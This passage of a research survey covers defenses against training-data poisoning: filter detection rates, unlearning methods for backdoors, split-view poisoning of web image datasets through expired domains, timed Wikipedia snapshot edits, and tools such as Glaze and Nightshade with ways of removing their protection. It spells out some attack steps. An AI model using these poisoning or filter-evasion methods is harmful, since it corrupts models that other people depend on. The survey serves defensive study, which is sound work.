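| Attack | Items needed | Items to insert past a 99% filter | Inserted items relative to clean data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean-label image, only the last layer retrained | 1 | 100 | 5.6% |
| One picture misclassified by an image-text model | 3 | 300 | 0.01% |
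| Single-pixel backdoor in CIFAR-10 | 125 | 12,500 | 25% |
| Gibberish backdoor, 13-billion-parameter model | 250 | 25,000 | 0.016% of tokens |
| Patch backdoor in an image-text model | 300 | 30,000 | 1% |

A 99% filter would probably defeat the CIFAR-10 backdoor, because few attackers can add 12,500 images to a dataset of 50,000 unnoticed. It offers much less protection to a large collection scraped from the web. According to Anthropic, attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get any data into the training set, and less by how many items they can add.

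The formula assumes that the filter catches or misses each item independently. This is unlikely if the items resemble one another, since a filter that misses one will probably miss the others. An attacker with a copy of the filter could also test 25,000 items and plant only the 250 that pass. This is harder if the filter's result for each item depends on the rest of the training set, as it does with spectral signatures.

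Similarity can also help the defender. A group of 25,000 items with the same trigger is easier to notice than a group of 250, and even the adaptive backdoors of Qi and colleagues became detectable in larger numbers. If a reviewer recognizes the trigger phrase in one document, a text search will find every other document that contains it.

Poisoned items also differ in how much they contribute to an attack. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), who introduced the EPIC filter in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, looked for the smallest subset of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images that could make a targeted attack succeed. When the network was trained from scratch, 40 images (8%) were enough. A filter could therefore detect the other 460 (92%) without stopping the attack, while a filter that detected only those 40 could stop it. When the defender retrained just the last layer of an existing network,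 about 90% of the poisoned images contributed, so the detection rate was a better guide to a filter's effect on the attack.

### Retraining when some poison is left

A defender who discovers the poison only after training can try machine unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training examples, ideally without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed unlearning mainly for privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data and the company knows exactly what to delete. The ideal result is then the model the company would get by retraining without that data, and unlearning tries to approximate it with less computation.

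In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) point out that a defender rarely has a complete list of the poisoned data. They put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and gave those 500 the same wrong label. They tested each unlearning method with 10% of the poisoned images identified, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured how often the repaired model correctly classified new images with the patch.

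Retraining from scratch did not help when the defender had identified less than 80% of the poison, because more than 100 poisoned images remained in the training set and the new model learned the trigger again. The trends were similar when Goel and colleagues poisoned only 100 images in total, so a few dozen may be enough for a model to learn this trigger. Other triggers are more fragile. One that Tran and colleagues tested almost stopped working after retraining, although their filter had missed 57 poisoned images.

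*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains why a trigger comes back easily. Every poisoned image contains the same pattern, so a network can learn the rule from a few of them and apply it to any image with that pattern. Random labelling mistakes have nothing in common, so each one the defender misses mostly affects the model's answer for that image.

An incomplete deletion can even set off an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who plants a set of examples that have little effect together, then asks the model's owner to delete some of them. Once the model no longer reflects those, the rest cause it to misclassify a chosen image. A filter that removed the same examples would presumably have the same effect.

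Before retraining, a defender could use the known poison to look for the rest, as the SAGE filter does. Goel and colleagues warn that finding the rest may be impossible when the known poisoned set is small, the data have many dimensions and the manipulation is hard to see.

### Removing a trigger from a partial list

One method in the tests by Goel and colleagues did work with a short list. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) looks for weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the rest of the data, and shrinks them. If $I_{U,i}$ measures how sensitive the loss on the known poison is to weight $\theta_i$, and $I_{S,i}$ does the same for the other data, then

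$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i \cdot \min\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{I_{S,i}}{I_{U,i}},\; 1\right) \quad \text{whenever } I_{U,i} > c\, I_{S,i}$$

The constants $c$ and $\lambda$ set how many weights the method changes and by how much. SSD removed the effect of the white patch when the defender had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. But it reduced accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.9 points, from 90.5%.

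SSD works here because the trigger relies on a few weights. For some of these weights, the ratio of the two sensitivities was around 800. When Goel and colleagues instead swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, no ratio reached 200, and SSD didn't help at all.

Later methods do less damage. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, modified SSD and reduced its average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41% in their tests. REM, the method of Schoepf and colleagues, deals with the poison that the defender hasn't found:

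1. Add spare neurons to the trained network.
2. Train the original neurons to stop giving the known poisoned images their wrong labels, without using any other data. This also damages accuracy on clean images.
3. Repair that damage by training on the whole dataset, including the undiscovered poison. All the known poisoned images pass through the same spare neurons, which encourages the network to store the bad rule there.
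4. Delete the spare neurons.

In a CIFAR-10 test where the defender had identified half of the poisoned images, the share of poisoned images that got the attacker's label fell from 99% to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Schoepf and colleagues also averaged results over triggers, swapped classes and random labelling mistakes, with 10% to 100% of the bad images identified. REM correctly labelled 81% of the corrupted images, compared with 54% for retraining and 35% for no repair. REM and retraining were about equally accurate on clean images.

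A defender without the training data can try CUTS, from Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*. The defender puts the suspected trigger on some new images, gives them the attacker's label and briefly trains the model on them, which makes the backdoor stronger. The difference between the new weights $\theta_{\text{worse}}$ and the old weights $\theta$ gives a direction in which the model gets worse, so the defender moves the opposite way:

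$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{worse}} - \theta)$$

The defender chooses the smallest $\alpha$ for which the trigger works on at most 1% of those images. Mozafari and colleagues report that this nearly eliminates simple triggers with little loss of accuracy. But the defender must already know what the trigger looks like, and clean-label poison aimed at a single picture has no trigger to copy.

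All of these tests used fairly simple corruptions. Goel and colleagues say that future methods should face attackers who know how the unlearning works.

### Unlearning can fail with a complete list

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) made the defender's job easier by identifying every poisoned example, but they used stronger attacks. They tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and on GPT-2, a small language model. Each method could use up to 10% of the computing used for the original training, and none removed every kind of poison.

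The simplest method, continuing to train on the clean images, worked well against poison meant to lower overall accuracy. A model trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,250 poisoned images had an accuracy of 69.6%. Ten more epochs (passes through the data) on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But retraining only the last three layers lowered accuracy to 43.3%, and gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the poisoned examples, lowered it to 10%.

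Further training on clean images typically failed to undo the effect of targeted poison, even though overall accuracy looked good. No other method fully removed the effect either. This result rests on few cases, because the attack had initially worked on only about 29 of the 100 target images.

A more sensitive test supports the same conclusion. Pawelczyk and colleagues added random noise $\xi$ to some training images and kept a record of it. The noise does no noticeable harm, but a model that has trained on it retains a trace. They measured this with

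$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\epsilon_p \|g\|_2}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the clean version of the image, and $\epsilon_p$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has no memory of the noise, $I$ averages zero. In one experiment the average had a size of 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 afterwards, so about two-thirds of the trace was still there. The test gets more sensitive as images get larger, so for once a high dimension helps the defender.

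Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poison moves a model further than the same number of ordinary images would, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. Poison may also move the model in a direction nearly at right angles to those that clean images can correct. In a linear regression with 1,000 dimensions, of which only 50 carried much information, they showed that the gradients from clean data barely pointed in the direction needed to undo the poison. The unused directions in which Manoj and Blum hid backdoors would cause the same problem.

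SSD failed in these tests too, even with the complete list. Pawelczyk and colleagues say their results differ from earlier ones because their attacks were more adversarial. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods on image classifiers, also found that success varied greatly with the type of poison and the setting, even when the defender had identified all the poison.

### Comparing the remedies

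The table compares what each remedy requires and how much of the attack remains afterward. The results come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Remedy | Cost | All poison identified | Some poison identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The full cost of training | Effect gone | Patch trigger survives if less than 80% is known |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 10% of training in the main test | Overall accuracy mostly recovers, but targeted poison usually survives | Patch trigger survives until most is known |
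| SSD | No retraining | Subtler poison survives | Patch trigger removed with 10% known, at a cost of 8.9 points of accuracy |
| REM | 5 epochs in one test | Not tested on targeted poison | Trigger success falls from 99% to about 10% with half known |
| CUTS | Brief training on new images | Needs a known trigger instead of a list | Simple triggers nearly eliminated |

Gradient ascent can save a lot of time. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which defends models that summarize text, running it on about 1,000 detected examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and had little effect on summary quality. The method used very small steps and went back to an earlier version of the model if quality fell too far. These precautions may explain why gradient ascent didn't ruin this model, though it ruined the one in the CIFAR-10 test.

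Fine-tuning is also slow to remove backdoors from language models. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training.

If a model takes little compute to train, retraining is the better choice, preferably after another search for poison. If training takes a lot of compute and the trigger is known, it makes sense to try REM or CUTS first and test the result with that trigger. The defender can't run the same test for targeted poison without knowing which image the attacker chose.

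### What false positives do to rare data

A stricter filter may miss less poison, but it also deletes more clean images, often unusual ones. Yang and colleagues found that dropping the images with the highest loss removed many clean images without eliminating the poisoned ones that made the attack work.

Unusual images are also the hardest to replace. A network can still recognize a typical cat after one cat picture is removed from its training set, because thousands of others resemble it. An atypical example may have no close substitute, so the network may classify it correctly only if it was trained on it. Schoepf and colleagues define memorized examples this way.

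Overall accuracy can barely change even when a filter removes every clean image of a rare group. Suppose that a million training images include 1,000 of a rare animal. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% deletes about 10,000 clean images, which could include all 1,000 of the animal. If the test set has the same proportions, misclassifying every image of that animal lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. To notice the loss, a defender would have to check deletions and accuracy separately for each rare group.

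The model of Halder and colleagues has the same trade-off. Cutting off extreme values limits the influence of poison but also discards information from rare clean examples. In their simplest case, the error from this lost information shrinks only as $\tau^{-(q-1)}$ when the defender raises the threshold $\tau$. For $q = 3$, doubling the threshold reduces this error to a quarter but roughly doubles the influence each poisoned example can have.

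A false positive can do more harm in unlearning than in filtering. A filter that deletes a rare image leaves the model with one fewer example to learn from, while gradient ascent on that image trains the model to get it wrong. Goel and colleagues mention false positives as a complication but didn't include any in their experiments, so a defender with an imperfect filter should expect to lose more accuracy than the paper reports.

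## What happens with web-scale image collections and generative models?

In 2023, anyone with $60 could have taken control of tens of thousands of images in a popular training collection. Publishing a hash of each image blocks that attack without a detector, but it also causes many harmless images to be discarded. Filters that examine the images themselves have worked best against artists who alter their own pictures to stop image generators from copying them. There is much less evidence on whether they would catch an attacker hiding poison in a large model's training data.

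### Buying a share of a dataset

Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker can change the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could do this to real datasets. The largest image collections are too big, and legally too awkward, to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images from the original websites. One such list, LAION-5B, has about five billion entries.

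Some of the websites that host a dataset's images later close, and their domain names go back on sale. Whoever buys a domain decides what every later user downloads from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and the user see different images at the same address. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

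The table shows what $1,000 would have bought. The last three columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 | Images in that share | Full downloads per month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
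| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |

Older lists tend to contain more dead domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought enough dead domains to control 0.1% of its images.

The attack only affects people who download the images after the attacker buys the expired domains. Carlini and colleagues bought six such domains per dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone was still downloading the images. They returned an error message instead of an image, and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

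This attacker can't change the captions, so they have to buy domains whose images already have useful ones. To test whether that was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-text model on it. The model misclassified the attacker's chosen image in 60% of cases. With a different set of 1,000 images, the attacker could make an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

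For $1,000, an attacker could buy 204,000 of the images in LAION-400M, and a filter that caught 99% of them would still leave about 2,000. Many of those would have captions that don't suit the attack, but the attacker could concentrate on domains with captions that do.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images, and the only real match returned advertisements. But they checked only CC-3M and LAION-400M, and their latest copy of LAION-400M was from August 2022.

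A second attack requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Datasets built from Wikipedia use its official snapshots, and for the English edition the snapshot program starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and takes nearly a day. It visits the articles in the same order and at about the same speed each time, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach article $i$:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_i^{\text{prev}} - t_0^{\text{prev}})$$

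Here $t_0$ is the time the snapshot starts, and "prev" marks the times from the previous snapshot. If the attacker edits the article just before $t_i$, the change stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get malicious changes into 6.5% of English articles. They didn't expect anyone to reach that figure, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. The attack mainly threatens text datasets, though some image lists also include many pictures from Wikipedia.

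### Checking files instead of judging images

A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns a file of any size into a short code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The maintainer computes $h_i = H(x_i)$ when first collecting image $x_i$, and publishes it next to the address. A user who later downloads $x_i'$ from that address keeps it only if

$$H(x_i') = h_i$$

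An attacker who buys an expired domain can't pass this test with a new image. The defender doesn't need to know what poison looks like, so making it resemble clean images doesn't help the attacker.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, began publishing hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program, which accounted for about three-quarters of the traffic to their domains. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared didn't include hashes.

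One reason may be that a strict hash check would discard many harmless images. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures, and any of these changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the files from 2018. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, nearly all of them presumably harmless, which gives a false-positive rate of about 62%.

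A perceptual hash assigns similar codes to images that look alike, so it would keep most of these. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the defender is again relying on a detector that the attacker can study.

Hashes also don't help if an image was already poisoned when the maintainer first collected it. If an attacker posts poisoned images on their own website and a crawler collects them, their hashes will be valid. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors, which they estimate would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. For the web as a whole, where nobody has a trusted original to compare with, they suggest accepting an image and caption only if they appear together on many sites, which would force an attacker to control many sites.

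### Artists who alter their own pictures

Some artists protect their work with the same techniques that poisoners use. They own the images they alter, and anyone trying to filter those images may be ignoring the owners' wishes.

The two best-known tools are Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator represents it internally as if it were in another style. A generator trained on such pictures to copy the artist should then learn the wrong style. This resembles the clean-label attack of Shafahi and colleagues, in which a picture of a dog had the learned features of a fish. Nightshade is more aggressive and makes generators associate words with the wrong content. Its pictures still seem to people to match their captions, but their features belong to something else, and a generator trained on enough of them learns the mismatch. According to the LightShed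 project's website, people have downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times.

Glaze's developers had already disputed IMPRESS, a method of removing Glaze's protection. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), they criticized the method's evaluation for relying on automatic scores instead of human judges, and reported that the method did poorly on work by contemporary artists.

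Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) responded to both objections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected the work of five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, on 18 protected pictures per artist. Human judges compared imitations made from the protected art with imitations made from unprotected art. If the judges preferred those made from protected art half the time, the protection had achieved nothing, while a rate near zero would mean it had worked.

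The most successful method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to the protected picture and then enlarges it with a standard upscaling program. That program was trained on noisy pictures, so it removes the noise and much of the protection with it. The method's median success rate was above 40% against all three tools. The rate was about the same for historical artists (42.2%) as for contemporary ones (43.5%), so the method doesn't depend on the generator having already been trained on the artist's work.

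Glaze was weak even when nobody tried to remove it. With an ordinary training script, the judges preferred imitations of Glaze-protected art 30% of the time, whereas the results from Glaze's developers implied at most 10%. The two teams used different software and settings. Artists can't control which settings a forger uses, so a protection that depends on those settings is of little use.

The judges were online workers, not artists. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study that showed weaknesses in these tools. Protection also varied a lot between artists, and the tools don't show artists how well they are protected.

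Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, designed to resist these attacks. According to *GLEAN* (2024), they also reported that noisy upscaling and diffusion purification reduce picture quality. *GLEAN* describes a removal method trained on pictures protected with version 2.1 and reports promising results. The update also can't protect pictures that people have already downloaded.

### Detecting the protection

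Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a detector for protected pictures that can also remove the protection. Anyone can run the protection tools, so they made before-and-after pairs and trained a network to recognize the difference. For a new picture $x$, the network suppresses the content, estimates the protective change $\hat\delta$ and subtracts it:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

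Foerster and colleagues' detector caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. They also report that a single network can recognize several protection tools. Using two tools on one picture doesn't seem to help it avoid detection. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), applying Nightshade and then Glaze made the changes easier to detect.

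Removal is less certain than detection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested LightShed on Mist-protected pictures of cats. Human raters compared images from a generator trained on the cleaned pictures with images from one trained on unprotected pictures, and preferred the latter more than 85% of the time. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed didn't remove the protection. But this part of the study had only 15 raters, and they also saw no significant difference between images from generators trained on unprotected pictures and on protected, uncleaned ones. So LightShed may have damaged the pictures instead of failing to remove the protection.

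Removing these protections may not require a specialized tool. Pleimling and colleagues gave protected pictures to general-purpose image models with a short instruction such as "Denoise this image". This weakened all six protection schemes they tested, which included watermarks and defenses against deepfakes. More capable models did better, and raters preferred the results from OpenAI's GPT-4o image model to LightShed's. Image models have since improved, so current ones are probably at least as good at weakening protections.

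The researchers also tried to build a stronger protection by using one of these image models when creating it. When they tried this with a tool that protects photographs of faces, they could still remove the protection from 83% of the 17 pictures they tested. They think hiding the protection in an image's broad patterns may be more promising than hiding it in fine detail. A watermark hidden this way resisted the image models better, but cropping 0.7% of the picture destroyed it.

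### Why the filter has the advantage here

Detectors of adversarial examples usually lost because the attacker could study a finished detector before choosing an image. With protected art, the artist has to act first, and someone who downloads the picture can wait for a better way to remove the protection. Uploading a new version won't help if they kept the old one. Hönig and colleagues point out that the protection would have to survive every training method anyone might use on the picture in the future.

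The filter's designers can also get as many examples as they like. LightShed's training pairs came from public tools, whereas SAGE, Han and colleagues' filter, had to work with two known poisons. An attacker who keeps their method secret provides no such examples, so LightShed's 99.98% detection rate is weak evidence of how well it would detect unknown poison.

A malicious poisoner who posts a picture and leaves it there has some of the artist's disadvantage, but they only need to get past the filters in use when someone trains a model. A better filter can later clean the next dataset, but it doesn't repair a model already in use. Someone who buys an expired domain is in an even stronger position because they can keep updating the pictures until somebody downloads them.

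*Nightshade* (2023) argues that the tool still succeeds if a company detects the altered pictures and leaves them out, because it has then worked as a "do-not-train" filter. The paper also notes that any detector would have to process millions or billions of images. The "do-not-train" argument holds only if the company discards the pictures it detects, rather than cleaning them and training on them anyway. LightShed's designers say they want to help artists develop stronger tools, and they share their code only on request and for research.

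### Filters in current training pipelines

Large image datasets already go through a lot of automatic filtering, mostly for quality. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes three common procedures. LAION starts with 20 to 30 billion image-text pairs and keeps the 5.85 billion whose image and caption match well enough according to CLIP. In DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filters, one baseline keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs. The procedure for the image model DINOv2 ignores text. It searches 1.2 billion web images for ones similar to those in trusted collections such as ImageNet, which yields a dataset of 142 million.

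These filters probably remove some crude poison, such as pictures with obviously wrong captions. But an attacker can compute a picture's CLIP score before posting it, or start from a picture that resembles one in ImageNet. Split-view poisoning avoids LAION's filter because the maintainers ran it before publishing the list. The filter would only help if users ran it again on the images they downloaded.

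Gupta and Passerone propose adding a detector before training. They use ImageBind, an existing model with 1.2 billion parameters, to convert each image into learned features, and then train a simple classifier to separate clean images from attacked ones. The best version, a support vector machine, classified 900 images perfectly after training on only 100 others from the same set. It also did best on two collections of faces that it hadn't been trained on.

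This is an easy test, however. The attacked images were adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent, and the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual budget of 8/255. The detector did worse on Carlini and Wagner's subtler attack, for which there were only 100 images. Gupta and Passerone didn't train a large model on the attacked images to see whether the images harmed it, and nobody tried to evade the detector. The results show that ImageBind's features reveal one kind of strong, visible noise, but they don't show that the method would find a clean-label poison or a backdoor.

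Gupta and Passerone also review PatchSearch, a 2023 defense for models that learn from unlabelled images, which makes it a closer match for backdoors in web data. It trains a model on the suspect data, uses that model to find images with a suspicious patch, removes them and trains again. It only works for visible patches, and the defender has to train a model on the poisoned data first.

It is harder to say how companies filter the data for commercial image generators. Pleimling and colleagues, for example, describe the training details of GPT-4o's image model as unknown.

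### Campaigns to poison web data

In January 2026, The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to feed corrupted training data to AI companies' crawlers. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that this campaign or Nightshade has changed how a deployed model behaves. This could mean that filters removed the data, that there was too little of it, or that nobody outside the companies could check. An experiment that trains a model on a known number of altered images can't settle the question, because outsiders don't know how many such images reached a commercial model.

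Documented poisoning of real systems has mostly involved products that kept learning from their users. NIST's examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. In a third example, attackers submitted many slightly different samples of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that analyzes suspicious files, to get that ransomware misclassified. All three attacks targeted systems already in use and relied on them continuing to update. Someone who poisons a scraped image collection, by contrast, may have to wait months to see any effect and can't easily correct a mistake.

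### Official guidance

The March 2025 edition of NIST's guidance recommends a basic check for web data, in which the dataset's publisher provides hashes and the user verifies each download against them. It also mentions filtering, but warns that finding poison in a large training set may be very difficult. For backdoors, NIST notes that sanitization works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data, and less well when the attack is stealthy.

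NIST therefore recommends ordinary security measures as well, such as limiting who can change the training data and recording where each item came from and what has happened to it since. After cleaning a dataset, the defender can use cryptographic methods to show that nobody has altered it. NIST also advises developers to treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system, so that a poisoned model can do less damage.

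Once someone has found a poisoned image, a provenance record can help the defender find everything else from the same source and remove it before retraining, including images that no detector flagged. The record can't show that an image is harmless, and for a scraped picture it may contain little more than a web address and a date.
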